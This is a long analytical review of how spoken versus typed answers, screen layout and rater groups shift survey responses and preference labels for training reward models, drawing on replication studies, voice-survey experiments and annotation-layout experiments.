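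A voice assistant that asks "Was that helpful?" is asking users to rate its own work. People may answer with a white lie when another person asks this. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people are also polite to computers. In experiments of this type, a computer teaches the participant some facts, gives a test and then praises its own teaching. The participant rates the computer's performance either on the same machine or elsewhere. People gave higher ratings when they answered on the machine that had taught them, both in a version with a synthetic or recorded voice and in a text-only version.

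The effect has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the first study of this kind, from 1994, which had only ten people in each group. (CASA, short for "computers are social actors", is the idea that people automatically treat computers as they treat each other.) In 1994, ratings averaged 5.6 when given on the same computer and 4.5 when given on a different one. With 132 participants, Heyselaar found an average of 5.7 in both groups. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 1999 paper, which used a robot in 2020, and classes it as failed.

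Heyselaar suggests that people are polite to machines only while the machines are new. In the early 1990s, a computer that commented on its own performance was a novelty. Heyselaar also acknowledges that today's participants may assume all computers share data, and so be polite on the second machine too. The replication could have tested this by including a group who gave their ratings on paper, but it left out that group, which was the third in the original experiment.

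If novelty explains the earlier politeness towards computers, people may still be polite when talking to a language model. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts this because chatbots are still emerging and send stronger social signals than a desktop computer could. Recent experiments test the prediction only indirectly. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 chatbot experiment and found that human-sounding wording still made the chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. In *One size fits all?* (2026), people were less considerate towards robots than they are towards humans.

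None of these three studies measured whether people rate an assistant more kindly when the assistant itself asks for the rating. A developer could test this by randomly assigning half of the rating requests to the assistant and the other half to a neutral screen.

### Open questions

The results look quite different when people have to answer in their own words. In *Innovating the collection of open-ended answers*, Gavras, Höhne and colleagues (2022) asked smartphone users in Germany six open questions about the country's most important problem, the chancellor and four parties. All the participants had said they were willing both to write and to speak. Everyone read the questions on the screen, then half, chosen at random, typed their answers and the other half recorded them like voice messages.

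Spoken answers were longer on all six questions, and significantly longer on five. When the question was about the Greens, for example, spoken answers averaged 39 words and typed ones 23. Spoken answers also covered more topics per answer on five of the six questions. But across all respondents, typed answers covered a somewhat wider range of topics on five questions. People who typed mentioned particular policies and past events, such as a contested welfare reform, while people who spoke kept to broader and more recent matters and often described how they were forming an opinion. Gavras and colleagues also listed the ten most common topics for each format, and three to seven topics appeared on both lists, depending on the question.

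Gavras and colleagues expected speech to be less guarded, because a speaker can't easily go back and soften a phrase. They scored each answer with a dictionary that assigns positive or negative values to words. As predicted, spoken answers were more negative about the country's main problem and more positive about two parties. But typed answers were more negative about the AfD, a far-right party.

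The scoring method makes these figures hard to interpret. The score is the logarithm of the positive total divided by the negative total, with 0.001 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. An answer whose only emotional word has a value of −0.3 scores about −5.7. Adding one equally positive word raises the score to 0. Longer answers have more chances to include both kinds of word, so length alone can change the score. A developer who used similar software to convert users' spoken remarks into ratings would face the same problem.

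One way to judge answers without counting words is criterion validity, or how well the answers predict what they should. *Evaluating political parties* (Gavras and Höhne, 2022), which reports on the same number of respondents, found that voice answers about parties had somewhat higher criterion validity than text answers. Gavras and Höhne consider the evidence too thin for firm conclusions.

A larger set of experiments had a similar result. Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza (2024), in *We Need to Talk*, ran three surveys in Italy, on artificial intelligence, pensions and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and randomly assigned people to type or record their answers. The 7,766 usable answers averaged about 11 words when typed and 25 when spoken. Spoken answers used simpler and more repetitive language, but a language model graded them 0.67 points higher for information on a scale from 1 to 10, where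 the average grade was 3.4. *Information content in text and voice response formats for open-ended survey questions* found a smaller advantage in a US sample, where spoken answers were longer but only slightly more informative by a statistical measure called entropy.

Galasso and colleagues told the grading model to ignore length, but it is hard to verify that the model did so when one set of answers is more than twice as long as the other. A separate check on one question is more convincing because both people and software coded the answers. Respondents were asked at what age workers should be able to retire. Those who typed were more likely to name a single rule for everyone, while those who spoke more often distinguished between occupations or social groups.

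Speakers also talked more about themselves. They used first-person verbs more often, by 13 percentage points. The software found a personal experience in 8% of all answers, and the share was 3 points higher for spoken answers than for typed ones. Some developers may want raters to explain their choices, and speech could bring out reasons that a click or a few typed words would leave out. But raters would probably also talk more about their own circumstances and less about the outputs.

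### People who decline to speak

These advantages were measured only among the people who answered, and far fewer people answer when they have to speak. In the German experiment, 45% of those assigned to speak dropped out, compared with 13% of those assigned to type. Many of the speakers who finished skipped questions. Based on the counts Gavras and colleagues give for their analyses, roughly 84% of the people assigned to type answered any given question, but only about 40% of those assigned to speak did. In the Italian surveys, 65% of those assigned to speak finished, compared with 98% of those assigned to type.

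These losses partly undo the random assignment. The two German groups still matched on age, sex, education and phone skills, but Greens voters made up 32% of those who typed and 26% of those who spoke, and AfD voters made up 12% of those who typed and 9% of those who spoke. Differences between typed and spoken answers about these parties may therefore be partly due to differences in which voters remained. In Italy, men, people who were not retired, smartphone users and those confident with technology were slightly overrepresented among those who spoke.

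The method of voice input also matters. Revilla, Couper and colleagues, in *Testing the Use of Voice Input in a Smartphone Web Survey*, asked some iPhone users to dictate their answers, which the phone turned into text, and some Android users to record audio. Each group had a control group that typed. Both voice methods took less time than typing. Audio recording led to far more missing answers than typing, but the answers people gave were longer and more elaborate. Dictation led to only slightly more missing answers, but fewer of the answers were valid and they contained less information. Because the method depended on the phone, some of the contrast between dictation and recording may come from differences between iPhone and Android owners.

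Better instructions don't seem to solve the problem. In *Improving the Use of Voice Recording in a Smartphone Survey*, a follow-up in Spain, rewording the instructions did not reduce the number of missing answers. Asking people first whether they were somewhere they could record did help, but a substantial share were still unwilling or unable to do it. Galasso and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as people get used to answering surveys by voice message. That is plausible when people don't record because it is unfamiliar, but less so when they are on a train or in an office.

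Dropping out was much less common in the iPhone interviews, where 92% of those who started by voice finished, as did 89% of those who started by text. These respondents had agreed to an interview in advance, were to receive $20 and only had to give short answers. The reluctance therefore seems to depend on the task and the setting as well as on speaking itself.

### Why the two sets of results differ

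If we looked only at the iPhone interviews, we would conclude that speaking makes answers worse, and if we looked only at the open questions, that it makes them richer. The experiments differ in what "voice" and "text" involved:

| Group | Question | Answer | Who or what waits for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schober and colleagues, voice | Heard | Spoken | A person or a speech system |
| Schober and colleagues, text | Read | One character or a number | Nobody in real time |
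| *Video in Survey Interviews*, live | Heard | Spoken | A person |
| *Video in Survey Interviews*, recorded | Heard | Clicked or typed | Nobody |
| Gavras and colleagues, voice | Read | Spoken | A recorder |
| Gavras and colleagues, text | Read | Typed in full | Nobody |

Effort accounts for much of the disagreement. For a closed question, sending "b" takes about as little effort as saying it, so the written format keeps its advantage of extra time without requiring more work. For an open question, typing several sentences on a phone is slow. Galasso and colleagues cite a finding that people speak short messages in English three times as fast as they type them. People who type may leave out things they would have said aloud.

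The recorder also removes most of the time pressure. A person can read the question, think and press the button when ready, whereas a caller expects a reply within seconds. The topics were also less sensitive than in the iPhone study, which asked about the number of sexual partners. Gavras and colleagues asked for opinions about the chancellor, and note that they asked nothing especially sensitive. Their suggestion that speech might reduce social desirability bias applies to a recorder, and their data don't test it on sensitive topics. The iPhone study's finding that speech increases the bias applies to a live conversation.

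The two literatures also use different measures of a good answer, with one based on precise numbers and admissions and the other on counts of words, topics and reasons. A spoken answer can give many reasons and still contain a rounded number, so both findings could be true of the same person.

The voice assistant described earlier belongs in the first row of the table, with a speech system waiting for the answer. The user answers a closed question in a word or two, so the iPhone interviews are the more relevant evidence for this kind of preference label, and the advantages of speech on open questions mostly don't apply. An app that lets users record a comment whenever they like is closer to the German and Italian surveys.

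### Which preference labels the same causes could affect

Choosing between two outputs differs from reporting on one's own life because there is nothing to count and usually little to confess. The causes of the differences between spoken and typed survey answers may still carry over, but each would affect only some preference tasks.

Time pressure should matter most when a careful rater would need to check something, such as a calculation, a quotation or a late step in a set of instructions. A listener who has to reply at once will more often go by a general impression. In a Bradley–Terry model, the voice channel would then have a lower slope on such prompts, while its slope for a choice between two jokes would hardly change. Letting people replay the answers and respond when they are ready should reduce the effect.

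On sensitive topics, social presence could push spoken verdicts towards the safer choice, such as an evasive answer to a question about sex rather than a frank one. When labelling harm, people may feel they ought to call an offensive answer harmful, whatever they think of it.

The survey figures show roughly how much a bias of that size would matter. The difference between 36.6% and 46.4% of respondents saying they have smoked is about 0.4 in log-odds, the scale used for reward differences in the Bradley–Terry model. If speaking aloud lowered the score of the more embarrassing answer by 0.4, raters would choose the less embarrassing of two equally good answers about 60% of the time. The larger difference in reported exercise, about 0.8, would raise that to roughly 70%. These figures come from two of the questions with the clearest differences, so the bias in most comparisons should be much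 smaller.

The effect of speaking on preferences for flattery is harder to predict. Someone who has asked for comments on a poem may be embarrassed to say aloud that they prefer the answer calling it brilliant, and social presence would then make them more likely to choose the more critical answer. But if speech is more spontaneous, as Gavras and colleagues suppose, a speaker has less time to notice the flattery and discount it. None of the survey experiments shows which of these opposing effects is stronger.

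People who are polite to the assistant would rate all its answers more leniently. This would cancel out when they compare two of its answers, but it could inflate ratings that the assistant itself asks for. The failed replications make this less of a worry than it would have seemed in 1999.

Raters can fall into habits during long sessions. Suppose that in one comparison out of five, a rater stops listening and says "the second one" regardless. If the order of the answers is shuffled, those labels are random, and an answer that should win 73% of the time wins 68%. The reward model then estimates a gap of about 0.8 instead of 1. It is unclear whether speaking makes such habits more or less common, because the survey experiments found conflicting results on straightlining. Their opinion batteries also had at most seven statements, so they provide no evidence about what happens after a hundred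 comparisons.

Refusal to speak is the survey finding that applies most directly to preference labels, because it depends on where people are and who can hear them and very little on the question. It can change the labels even if nobody's judgement changes. Suppose 60% of an assistant's users prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. When asked aloud for a verdict, half of the first group reply but only a quarter of the second. The overall response rate is then 40%, about the same as in the German experiment, and 75% of the recorded labels favour the short answer. Training on these labels would produce a gap of 1.1 between the two answers' rewards, while the users' real split implies 0.4. A developer who stores only completed labels can't detect this, so the log needs to include every unanswered request for a verdict.

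## Experiments that compare reading and listening to model responses

Testing whether preference labels change with the channel requires giving raters the same AI outputs in different forms. Broukhim and colleagues varied the presentation channel by having one group of raters read pairs of answers and another group listen to them. Both groups recorded their preferences on the same on-screen slider, so the experiment didn't test the response channel, such as whether people who say "the second one" aloud would have clicked on the same answer.

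### How the experiment worked

Broukhim and colleagues picked 100 exchanges, each with two competing answers, from the PRISM dataset. They included only conversations in which users had not been steered towards controversial subjects. To ensure length varied, they drew 25 of the 100 from the tenth of exchanges whose answers differed most in length, by at least 449 characters. They used Kokoro speech software to read all 200 answers aloud in one neutral female voice.

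The researchers replaced recordings that contained mispronunciations and removed anything that might offend or distress people. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about responses on sex, illness or politics, the topics where survey research gives the most reason to expect the channel to matter.

The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel, and randomly assigned half to read and half to listen. In an attention check, participants chose between a sensible answer and a nonsensical one. Excluding the 12 who preferred the nonsense left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each judged 20 exchanges, so every answer got about nine ratings per channel. More than 90% of each group finished, so the comparison avoids the heavy dropout that weakened the experiments on spoken survey answers.

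Raters in both groups read the conversation up to that point and then received the two answers one after the other. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay it, while readers could reread freely. Everyone scored each answer from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect") on a slider that hid the number, then chose a winner or a tie. They could also type a reason.

Two details limit how well the groups represent real feedback channels. Text raters usually see both answers side by side, but these readers did not. The listeners, unlike the readers, also had to rate the sound quality of each clip.

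### Listeners are about as consistent as readers

For a single rater, the ICC was 0.312 for listening and 0.241 for reading. For the whole panel, it was 0.806 for listening and 0.738 for reading. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.094 and 0.120), so we can't conclude that listeners are more reliable, but there was also no evidence that they are less so.

Both single-rater figures are low. By the formula given earlier, three raters would reach about 0.58 for listening and 0.49 for reading. Getting near 0.75, which Broukhim and colleagues treat as good, would take about nine raters.

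These figures describe slider scores, but reward models usually learn from choices. For choices between one answer, a tie and the other answer, the study reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha was 0.157 for listeners and 0.217 for readers. This difference isn't significant either (p = 0.119), but here agreement was higher for reading, so the slightly higher ICC for listening may not hold for the labels a developer would train on.

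Reliability also depends on the prompts. In follow-up experiments, Broukhim and colleagues recalculated the readers' single-rater ICC on two sets of 30 prompts and got 0.147 and 0.085, below the 0.241 for all 100 prompts.

Raters in both groups sped up over the 20 comparisons, readers more than listeners, while their average ratings stayed level. Broukhim and colleagues interpret this as growing efficiency and suggest that sessions of up to an hour are workable. But average ratings could also stay level if raters stopped paying attention, so the result is weaker evidence that they stayed careful than it seems.

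### Differences in how raters use the scale

Listeners rated the responses about 6 points higher than readers did (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 11.3). This difference matters mainly if a developer compares a rating from one group with a rating from the other.

The groups also differed in how far apart they scored two answers when they chose a winner. Readers' scores differed by an average of 41.7 points, with a median of 34, while listeners' scores differed by an average of 27.9, with a median of 20. Broukhim and colleagues say listeners have a narrower decision threshold, meaning that they need a smaller difference to choose a winner.

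A lower bar for stating a preference is one possible explanation, but on its own it should also lead listeners to declare fewer ties, because more pairs would clear it. Tie rates were nearly equal on the 30 prompts for which the study gives them, at 34% for listeners and 36% for readers. Listeners may instead spread their scores less. Dividing each gap by the rater's own spread of scores shrinks the difference between the groups, from about 40% to about 26% on one set of 30 prompts, but doesn't remove it.

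If a developer uses a fixed cut-off to convert slider scores into winners, it can exclude a larger share of listeners' decisions than readers'. For example, if only a gap of 30 points or more counted as a preference, more than half of the readers' decisions would qualify, but fewer than half of the listeners' would. One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each channel.

Length raised ratings in both groups. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 4.92 points higher with readers and 3.52 points higher with listeners. The difference between these effects is only just significant (p = 0.045). Listeners can't judge length at a glance, which may be why it sways them less. The earlier worked example, in which listeners marked long answers down, was therefore too pessimistic for this material.

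Raters also scored the first answer 2.6 points lower than the second, and the effect was about the same for reading and listening. It seems to come from presenting the answers one after the other, which is unavoidable with audio but optional with text. Replaying could help, but listeners replayed the first clip after hearing the second in only 23% of trials. A developer who pools voice labels with ordinary side-by-side text labels would therefore add a recency effect that the text labels may not have.

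### Other voices and a spoken conversation

Results from a single synthetic voice are weak evidence for claims about listening, so Broukhim and colleagues repeated the experiment on 30 prompts with three other voices and 48 new listeners. In a second follow-up, on a different set of 30 prompts, they also played the earlier conversation aloud. One group of 22 listeners heard it in a single voice, and another group of 23 heard different voices for the user and the assistant.

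| Prompts | What raters read or heard | Average gap when declaring a winner |
|---|---|---|
| First set of 30 | Read everything | 41.4 |
| | Heard answers, original voice | 29.3 |
| | Heard answers, male voice from the same software | 28.1 |
| | Heard answers, a second female voice | 26.1 |
| | Heard answers, Chatterbox (fast and expressive) | 36.7 |
| Second set of 30 | Read everything | 31.9 |
| | Read the conversation, heard answers | 19.0 |
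| | Heard everything in one voice | 16.5 |
| | Heard everything in two voices | 29.1 |

Most of the voices reproduced the smaller gap, but Chatterbox came closer to the result for reading. It spoke at about 200 words a minute, compared with 158 for the original voice. A direct comparison between the two voices was inconclusive, with a 95% interval of −5 to +19 points for the difference. The effect of length varied more between voices. Longer answers gained more with Chatterbox than with readers on the same prompts, and much less with the male voice.

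The two-voice conversation is the closest to real use of a voice assistant, and its gap was almost the same as for reading. The small gaps in the main experiment may therefore be partly due to its unusual format, in which people read a conversation and then heard the answers. The evidence for this is borderline, since the interval for the difference between the two-voice group and the original listeners just includes zero.

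The single-voice group's ratings were unusual. Its single-rater ICC was 0.032, and 10 of its 22 members hardly moved the slider between answers. They may have lost interest because they heard both sides of the conversation in the same voice, or the pattern may be due to chance. Either way, the group's small gap is partly due to people who gave every answer a similar score.

"Voice" is therefore a poor label for a channel, because a developer who records only that a rater listened would merge groups of listeners that differ from each other about as much as some of them differ from readers.

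### What agreement on 53 prompts out of 100 means

For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues averaged the scores within each panel and identified the answer with the higher average. Readers and listeners had the same winner for 53 of the 100 prompts, compared with about 50 expected by chance. This result alone is not enough to conclude that readers' preferences are useless for predicting listeners'.

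That conclusion assumes that another panel of the same kind would pick the same winners. The panel ICCs of 0.806 and 0.738 don't establish this, because they describe how consistently raters score all 200 answers, and some of that consistency comes from differences between prompts. If both answers to one question deserve about 90 and both answers to another deserve about 50, any two panels will agree closely on the scores and the ICC will be high, but chance will still decide which answer to each question scores higher.

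A fairer benchmark is how often two halves of the same group agree. Broukhim and colleagues measured this for the 30 prompts in the spoken-conversation experiment by splitting each group of raters into random halves 400 times and counting how often both halves had the same winner. The halves agreed on 54% of prompts in the reading group and 56% in the listening group, with intervals running from 43% to about 70%. By the study's rule, only agreement between the two groups below that range would be evidence that the channel changed the winners, and the observed 53% is within it.

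The benchmark is too low for the full experiment, for two reasons. Half a panel has only four or five people, so its winner is less stable than a full panel's. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, the split-half figures imply that full panels of readers and listeners would agree on about 59% of those 30 prompts even if the channel made no difference. Those 30 prompts were also harder than average to agree on. The split-half figure for all 100 prompts is missing, but it would probably be higher. If it were 75%, for example, 53% would be strong evidence that the channel matters.

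Another result in the study suggests that the ratings were very noisy. A single rater favored the same answer as the full panel 60% of the time when listening and 61% when reading. Because each rater's scores count toward the panel's average, a panel of nine would produce a match rate of about 61% even if the scores were only normally distributed noise. Broukhim and colleagues put chance lower, at about 50%. Raters who scored both answers equally could not match the panel's choice, which lowered the observed rates, so there may have been some real preference, but it can't have been strong on most pairs.

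Agreement between the panels rose when the analysis kept only prompts on which both had a clear favourite. Noise would produce this pattern, because chance is more likely to change the winner when a contest is close. A channel effect would also produce it if the effect were large enough to change the winner in close contests but not in lopsided ones.

The size of the gaps between scores gives better evidence of a real effect. Broukhim and colleagues subtracted each rater's score for one answer from the score for the other, then compared these gaps between readers and listeners. Averaged over all prompts, the gap shifted by 1.7 points between the two groups, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.458). But a model that let the shift vary by prompt fitted the data clearly better (p < 0.001). The shifts had an estimated standard deviation of 12.93 points, so on about a third of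 prompts the shift would differ from the average by more than 13 points. This test accounts for noisy raters because it compares the difference between the groups with the variation within each group.

The shift can vary between prompts even if nobody prefers a different answer. If listeners merely scored the two answers to every prompt closer together than readers did, the shift would favour one answer on some prompts and the other on the rest, and would average out to zero. This compression is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on the 30 prompts for which the study reports the sources of variation, differences between answers accounted for more variation in the listeners' scores than in the readers'.

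Broukhim and colleagues also found that the winner changed for 68% of prompts that depend on the earlier conversation and 35% of prompts that make sense alone. These rates should be similar if noise were equal across prompts, but chance may reverse the winner more often on prompts with a conversation history. The prompts in the spoken-conversation experiment all had such a history, and they had the lowest reliability.

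Chance alone can't raise the expected rate above 50%, so 68% suggests real reversals. The two percentages and the total of 47 reversals imply about 37 context-dependent prompts. If each of these had a 50% chance of reversing, at least 68% would reverse about one time in 40. This is suggestive but weak evidence, particularly if the researchers examined several splits.

Together, the results make it likely that listening changes some preferences, but they don't show how many. The 53% figure doesn't mean that 47% of text labels would be wrong for speech.

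### Prompts on which the winner changed

The most extreme cases suggest how listening could change which answer people prefer. In one, a user asked for an interesting fact about fishes. Answer A gave three facts at some length, and answer B gave one. Readers scored A at 82 and B at 48, while listeners scored A at 58 and B at 91. A reader praised A for giving facts as requested, but a listener complained that it went off course because the user wanted only one. Averaging the two panels equally would reduce the gap to about 1 point, even though each group separates the answers by more than 30. A reward model trained on those averages would learn to rate the two answers as equally good.

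Another user asked for a six-month professional wrestling story arc. One answer had a richer story, but its champion was crowned after three months and the text broke off in the middle. Readers scored it 45 and listeners scored it 90, while both groups scored the other answer 73. Some listeners noticed that it broke off but forgave it. The missing months are harder to notice in more than a minute of narration than on a page.

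In the third case, someone was looking for something light to watch. One of the two answers gave a reasonable recommendation, then added an invented continuation of the dialogue. Readers skipped the extra lines and scored the two answers almost equally. Listeners had to hear them, and scored that answer 34 and the other 75.

These shifts total 67, 45 and 44 points. The variation reported for the second set of prompts implies that noise alone would produce shifts with a standard deviation of about 14 points. The three shifts are therefore probably real, though picking the largest out of 100 exaggerates their size. For an ordinary prompt, the noise is as large as the estimated channel effect, and nine raters per group are too few to tell whether the winner changed.

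Developers should also treat these cases differently. The fish answers may reflect a real preference for brevity in speech, which a voice assistant should learn. With the wrestling story, listeners seem to have missed a failure to follow the request, so the readers' labels are better evidence even for a voice assistant, unless its users wouldn't care about the failure either. The invented dialogue is a defect in both channels, but only the listeners rated it down, so their labels might improve even a text chatbot.

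Broader patterns are harder to find. Broukhim and colleagues used software to sort the prompts by type. The preferred answer changed between reading and listening for 10 of 12 follow-up requests but only 9 of 25 factual questions. Prompt type did not significantly predict the size of the shift. The difference in length between the two answers predicted it better, but explained only about 5% of the variation. Broukhim and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that readers are better at checking facts and listeners respond more to a good story.

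In their typed reasons, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often than readers did, while readers more often used "detail" and "response". Listeners may have been judging whether an answer would help the user, and readers may have been judging how much information it contained. If so, raters in the two channels would mean different things by "better". However, word counts are only indirect evidence of this, and writing a reason was optional.

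### Original users and AI raters as benchmarks

PRISM also contains ratings from the people who held the conversations. On average, the new readers' scores were within half a point of these original ratings, although the readers had not asked the questions themselves. The listeners' scores were 7.3 points higher than the original ratings. The similar averages don't show that the new readers and the original users preferred the same answers. They also don't show that the readers' scores are more accurate than the listeners', because the original users read the answers too.

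Broukhim and colleagues then had AI models rate the same material, ten times per prompt in each channel. For the recordings, they chose models that process sound directly instead of reading a transcript. GPT-4o's average score for an answer differed from the human average by 12.3 points for audio and 14.3 for text. The difference between channels was larger for two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash, whose errors were 12 to 14 points for audio and 18 to 20 for text.

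Broukhim and colleagues' conclusion that AI ratings can stand in for human ones in both channels is too generous for preference labels. An error of 12 points on each answer is large when listeners declare a winner at a median gap of 20 points. The correlations with human scores, about 0.7 for audio, have the same weakness as the panel ICC, since a model can score well by predicting which prompts got good answers, even if it can't predict which of two answers people prefer.

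There is better evidence that AI models' scores can help developers decide which pairs of answers need extra raters. When a model scored two answers further apart, human raters also agreed more with each other, with rank correlations from 0.23 to 0.40 across models and channels. These correlations don't show whether readers and listeners would choose differently.

### Earlier findings on length and ease of understanding

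Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* that people judge answers differently when they hear them than when they read them. They selected 80 prompts that someone might say to a voice assistant, such as "How do I start running?", and had GPT-4 answer them. Raters either read an answer or heard a synthetic voice read it, and scored it from 0 to 2 on six criteria. Three people rated each spoken answer.

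| Criterion | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Right amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Right length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The last three differences are statistically significant. When raters marked a spoken answer down for length, they nearly always found it too long, and the main complaint about content was excess information.

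Nearly every answer got full marks for helpfulness and correctness, which left hardly any room for a difference between reading and listening to appear. The first three rows are therefore not good evidence that readers and listeners agree on those criteria. GPT-4 answers to simple questions are also a weak test of whether listeners miss errors. The raters scored single answers, so the results don't show how often a preference between two answers would change.

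The two experiments seem to conflict on length, since the listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment gave longer answers higher scores. But the questions were different. Cho and colleagues asked directly whether an answer was too long, while someone asked for an overall score may find an answer tiresome and still rate it above a short one that leaves something out. The fish prompt shows that a penalty for length can dominate when the user asked for little. A single length correction for all voice labels would therefore be hard to justify on this evidence.

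Cho and colleagues then collected SpeechPref, a set of about 20,000 preference pairs. Raters could only listen to the answers, which played in random order, and had to hear both in full before choosing. The researchers used the pairs to train two small language models, training some versions through a reward model and others directly on the preferences. They also tried instructions drawn from radio practice, such as using simple sentences and avoiding lists. Combining the instructions with preference training worked best. Listeners preferred the resulting answers to the original model's, or judged them equal, in about 76% of comparisons.

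This shows that labels from listeners are useful for training a voice assistant, but not that they are more useful than labels from readers, because the comparisons were with the original model and with instructions alone. To test that, a developer would need to have readers judge the same 20,000 pairs, train a second model on their labels, and let listeners compare the two models.

Later projects have mostly needed speech data quickly, so they have reused or generated labels. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) translates SpeechPref into Japanese, which assumes that a preference between two English recordings still holds after translation. *SageLM* (2025), a model for judging speech, draws part of its training data from UltraFeedback, a collection of written answers rated by GPT-4. Speech software reads the answers aloud but the ratings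 stay the same, so a spoken answer with an untidy ending would keep the score it received as text.

*Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* uses an AI judge to create more than 150,000 preference pairs from real spoken conversations. Some of these pairs concern timing, such as whether the assistant interrupts. Comparisons of typed chats contain no information about this, so adding them to the pool would not help with this part of a voice assistant's behaviour.

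## Experiments on screen layout, answer scales and rater groups

A developer who finds that spoken and typed preference labels differ also needs to know how much two sets of typed labels would differ. Labels can change with the number of questions on a screen, the answer scale or who the raters are, even when all raters read the same text and answer by clicking. Real voice and text data usually differ in these ways too. The randomised experiments on screen layout mostly concern labels for offensive tweets, but some of the work on scales and rater groups concerns preference labels.

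### One task on five screens

In an early experiment, *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested how the layout of a labelling task affects models trained on the labels. They randomly assigned each of 917 people in the United States to one of five layouts for marking whether tweets contained offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. The definitions and examples were the same in every layout. Each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels per layout, and each person labelled up to 50 tweets.

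The researchers then trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model often used to classify text, on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested it on the other 750 tweets, using the combined labels from all five layouts. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average the share of marked tweets that the model also marks and the share of unmarked tweets that it leaves unmarked, so guessing scores 0.5.

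| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hateful | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
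| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The one-screen layout produced the fewest marks of both kinds. For each question, the layouts with the fewest and most marks differed by about 0.3 in log-odds, not far below the 0.4 difference between spoken and texted answers about smoking in the iPhone interviews. Changing the screen layout can therefore shift labels about as much as changing the response channel shifts some survey answers.

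Kern and colleagues cannot say why the single screen had this effect. People may have satisficed, ticking one box and moving on, or seeing both options together may have made them think too hard about how they differ. The hate speech box also came first in every layout.

The effect may not carry over to other projects either. The same research group ran an earlier experiment, now part of Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025). People in that experiment marked 40% of tweets as offensive when both questions shared a screen and about 35% when they did not, the opposite of the later result. Different tweets or answer options could explain the reversal, but a correction estimated from the first experiment would have made the second one's labels worse.

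The trained models differed less than the labels. Accuracy varied by 3 points for offensive language and 2.3 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues also tested every model on each layout's labels, and models did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others. The choice of test labels mattered more. For offensive language, models scored below average on test labels from the one-screen layout, whichever layout they were trained on.

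This is direct evidence that a model trained under one setup can be used for another, but accuracy can hide differences between setups. Suppose one layout makes people more likely to call a tweet offensive. A model trained on those labels will flag more tweets, so it will catch more of the offensive ones but also wrongly flag more of the others. Its balanced accuracy may hardly change, but a company using it to moderate posts would notice the extra flags.

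The models' predictions give a better view. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

| Agreement between layouts | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels of three people | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| Predictions, one-screen model against the others | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.78 to 0.84 |
| Predictions, the other four models against each other | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

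For hate speech, models trained on labels from different layouts agreed with each other much more than the people did. Much of the disagreement among people was probably random, and training a model on 6,750 labels averages it out. For offensive language, the one-screen model agreed less with the other four models than they did with each other. Those four agreed closely even though each layout had its own raters, so chance differences between groups of raters are an unlikely explanation. The single screen seems to have changed what the model learned.

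### AI raters react to layout in their own way

Developers increasingly buy labels from language models as well as people, which adds another labeling setup to the pooled data. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 designs. The designs varied in whether the two questions appeared together and in what order, whether the model received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

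A model that repeated the same design nearly always gave the same labels (median kappa 0.91, on a scale much like alpha's). When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. A developer who checks an AI rater only by running it twice on the same design would miss this effect. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets marked as hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53%.

Reiter and colleagues compared the models with people using the labels from the five human layouts. The share of tweets that people marked had a standard deviation across layouts of 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. For the language models, the figures were 4.6 and 5.1, counting only designs that did not ask for confidence, since no human layout did. The human figures probably overstate the effect of layout, because each layout had different raters. For example, if the rates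 at which individual people marked tweets had a standard deviation of 20 points, the averages for groups of 180 would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points by chance.

The direction of the effects matters more for pooling than their size. Asking both questions together lowered the share marked offensive by 6 points among people and raised it by 2.7 points among the language models. Showing six tweets at once led three models to mark more hate speech and four to mark less. Developers therefore can't use a pilot with human raters to predict how an AI rater will respond to a new screen, and they can't reliably predict it from another AI rater's responses. Reiter and colleagues trained no models on these labels, so it is unknown how much of the variation would carry over to a trained model.

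### Order, fatigue and other ideas from surveys

Survey researchers have identified many things that distort answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that we should expect the same things to distort labels, but they acknowledge that little of this has been tested. The table summarizes the evidence as they describe it.

| Feature of the task | What survey research predicts | Evidence from labelling |
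|---|---|---|
| Several labels on one screen | Raters stop after the first plausible option | Randomised experiment on tweets found fewer marks |
| Late position in a session | Raters tire, or improve with practice | Marks become rarer over time; cause unknown |
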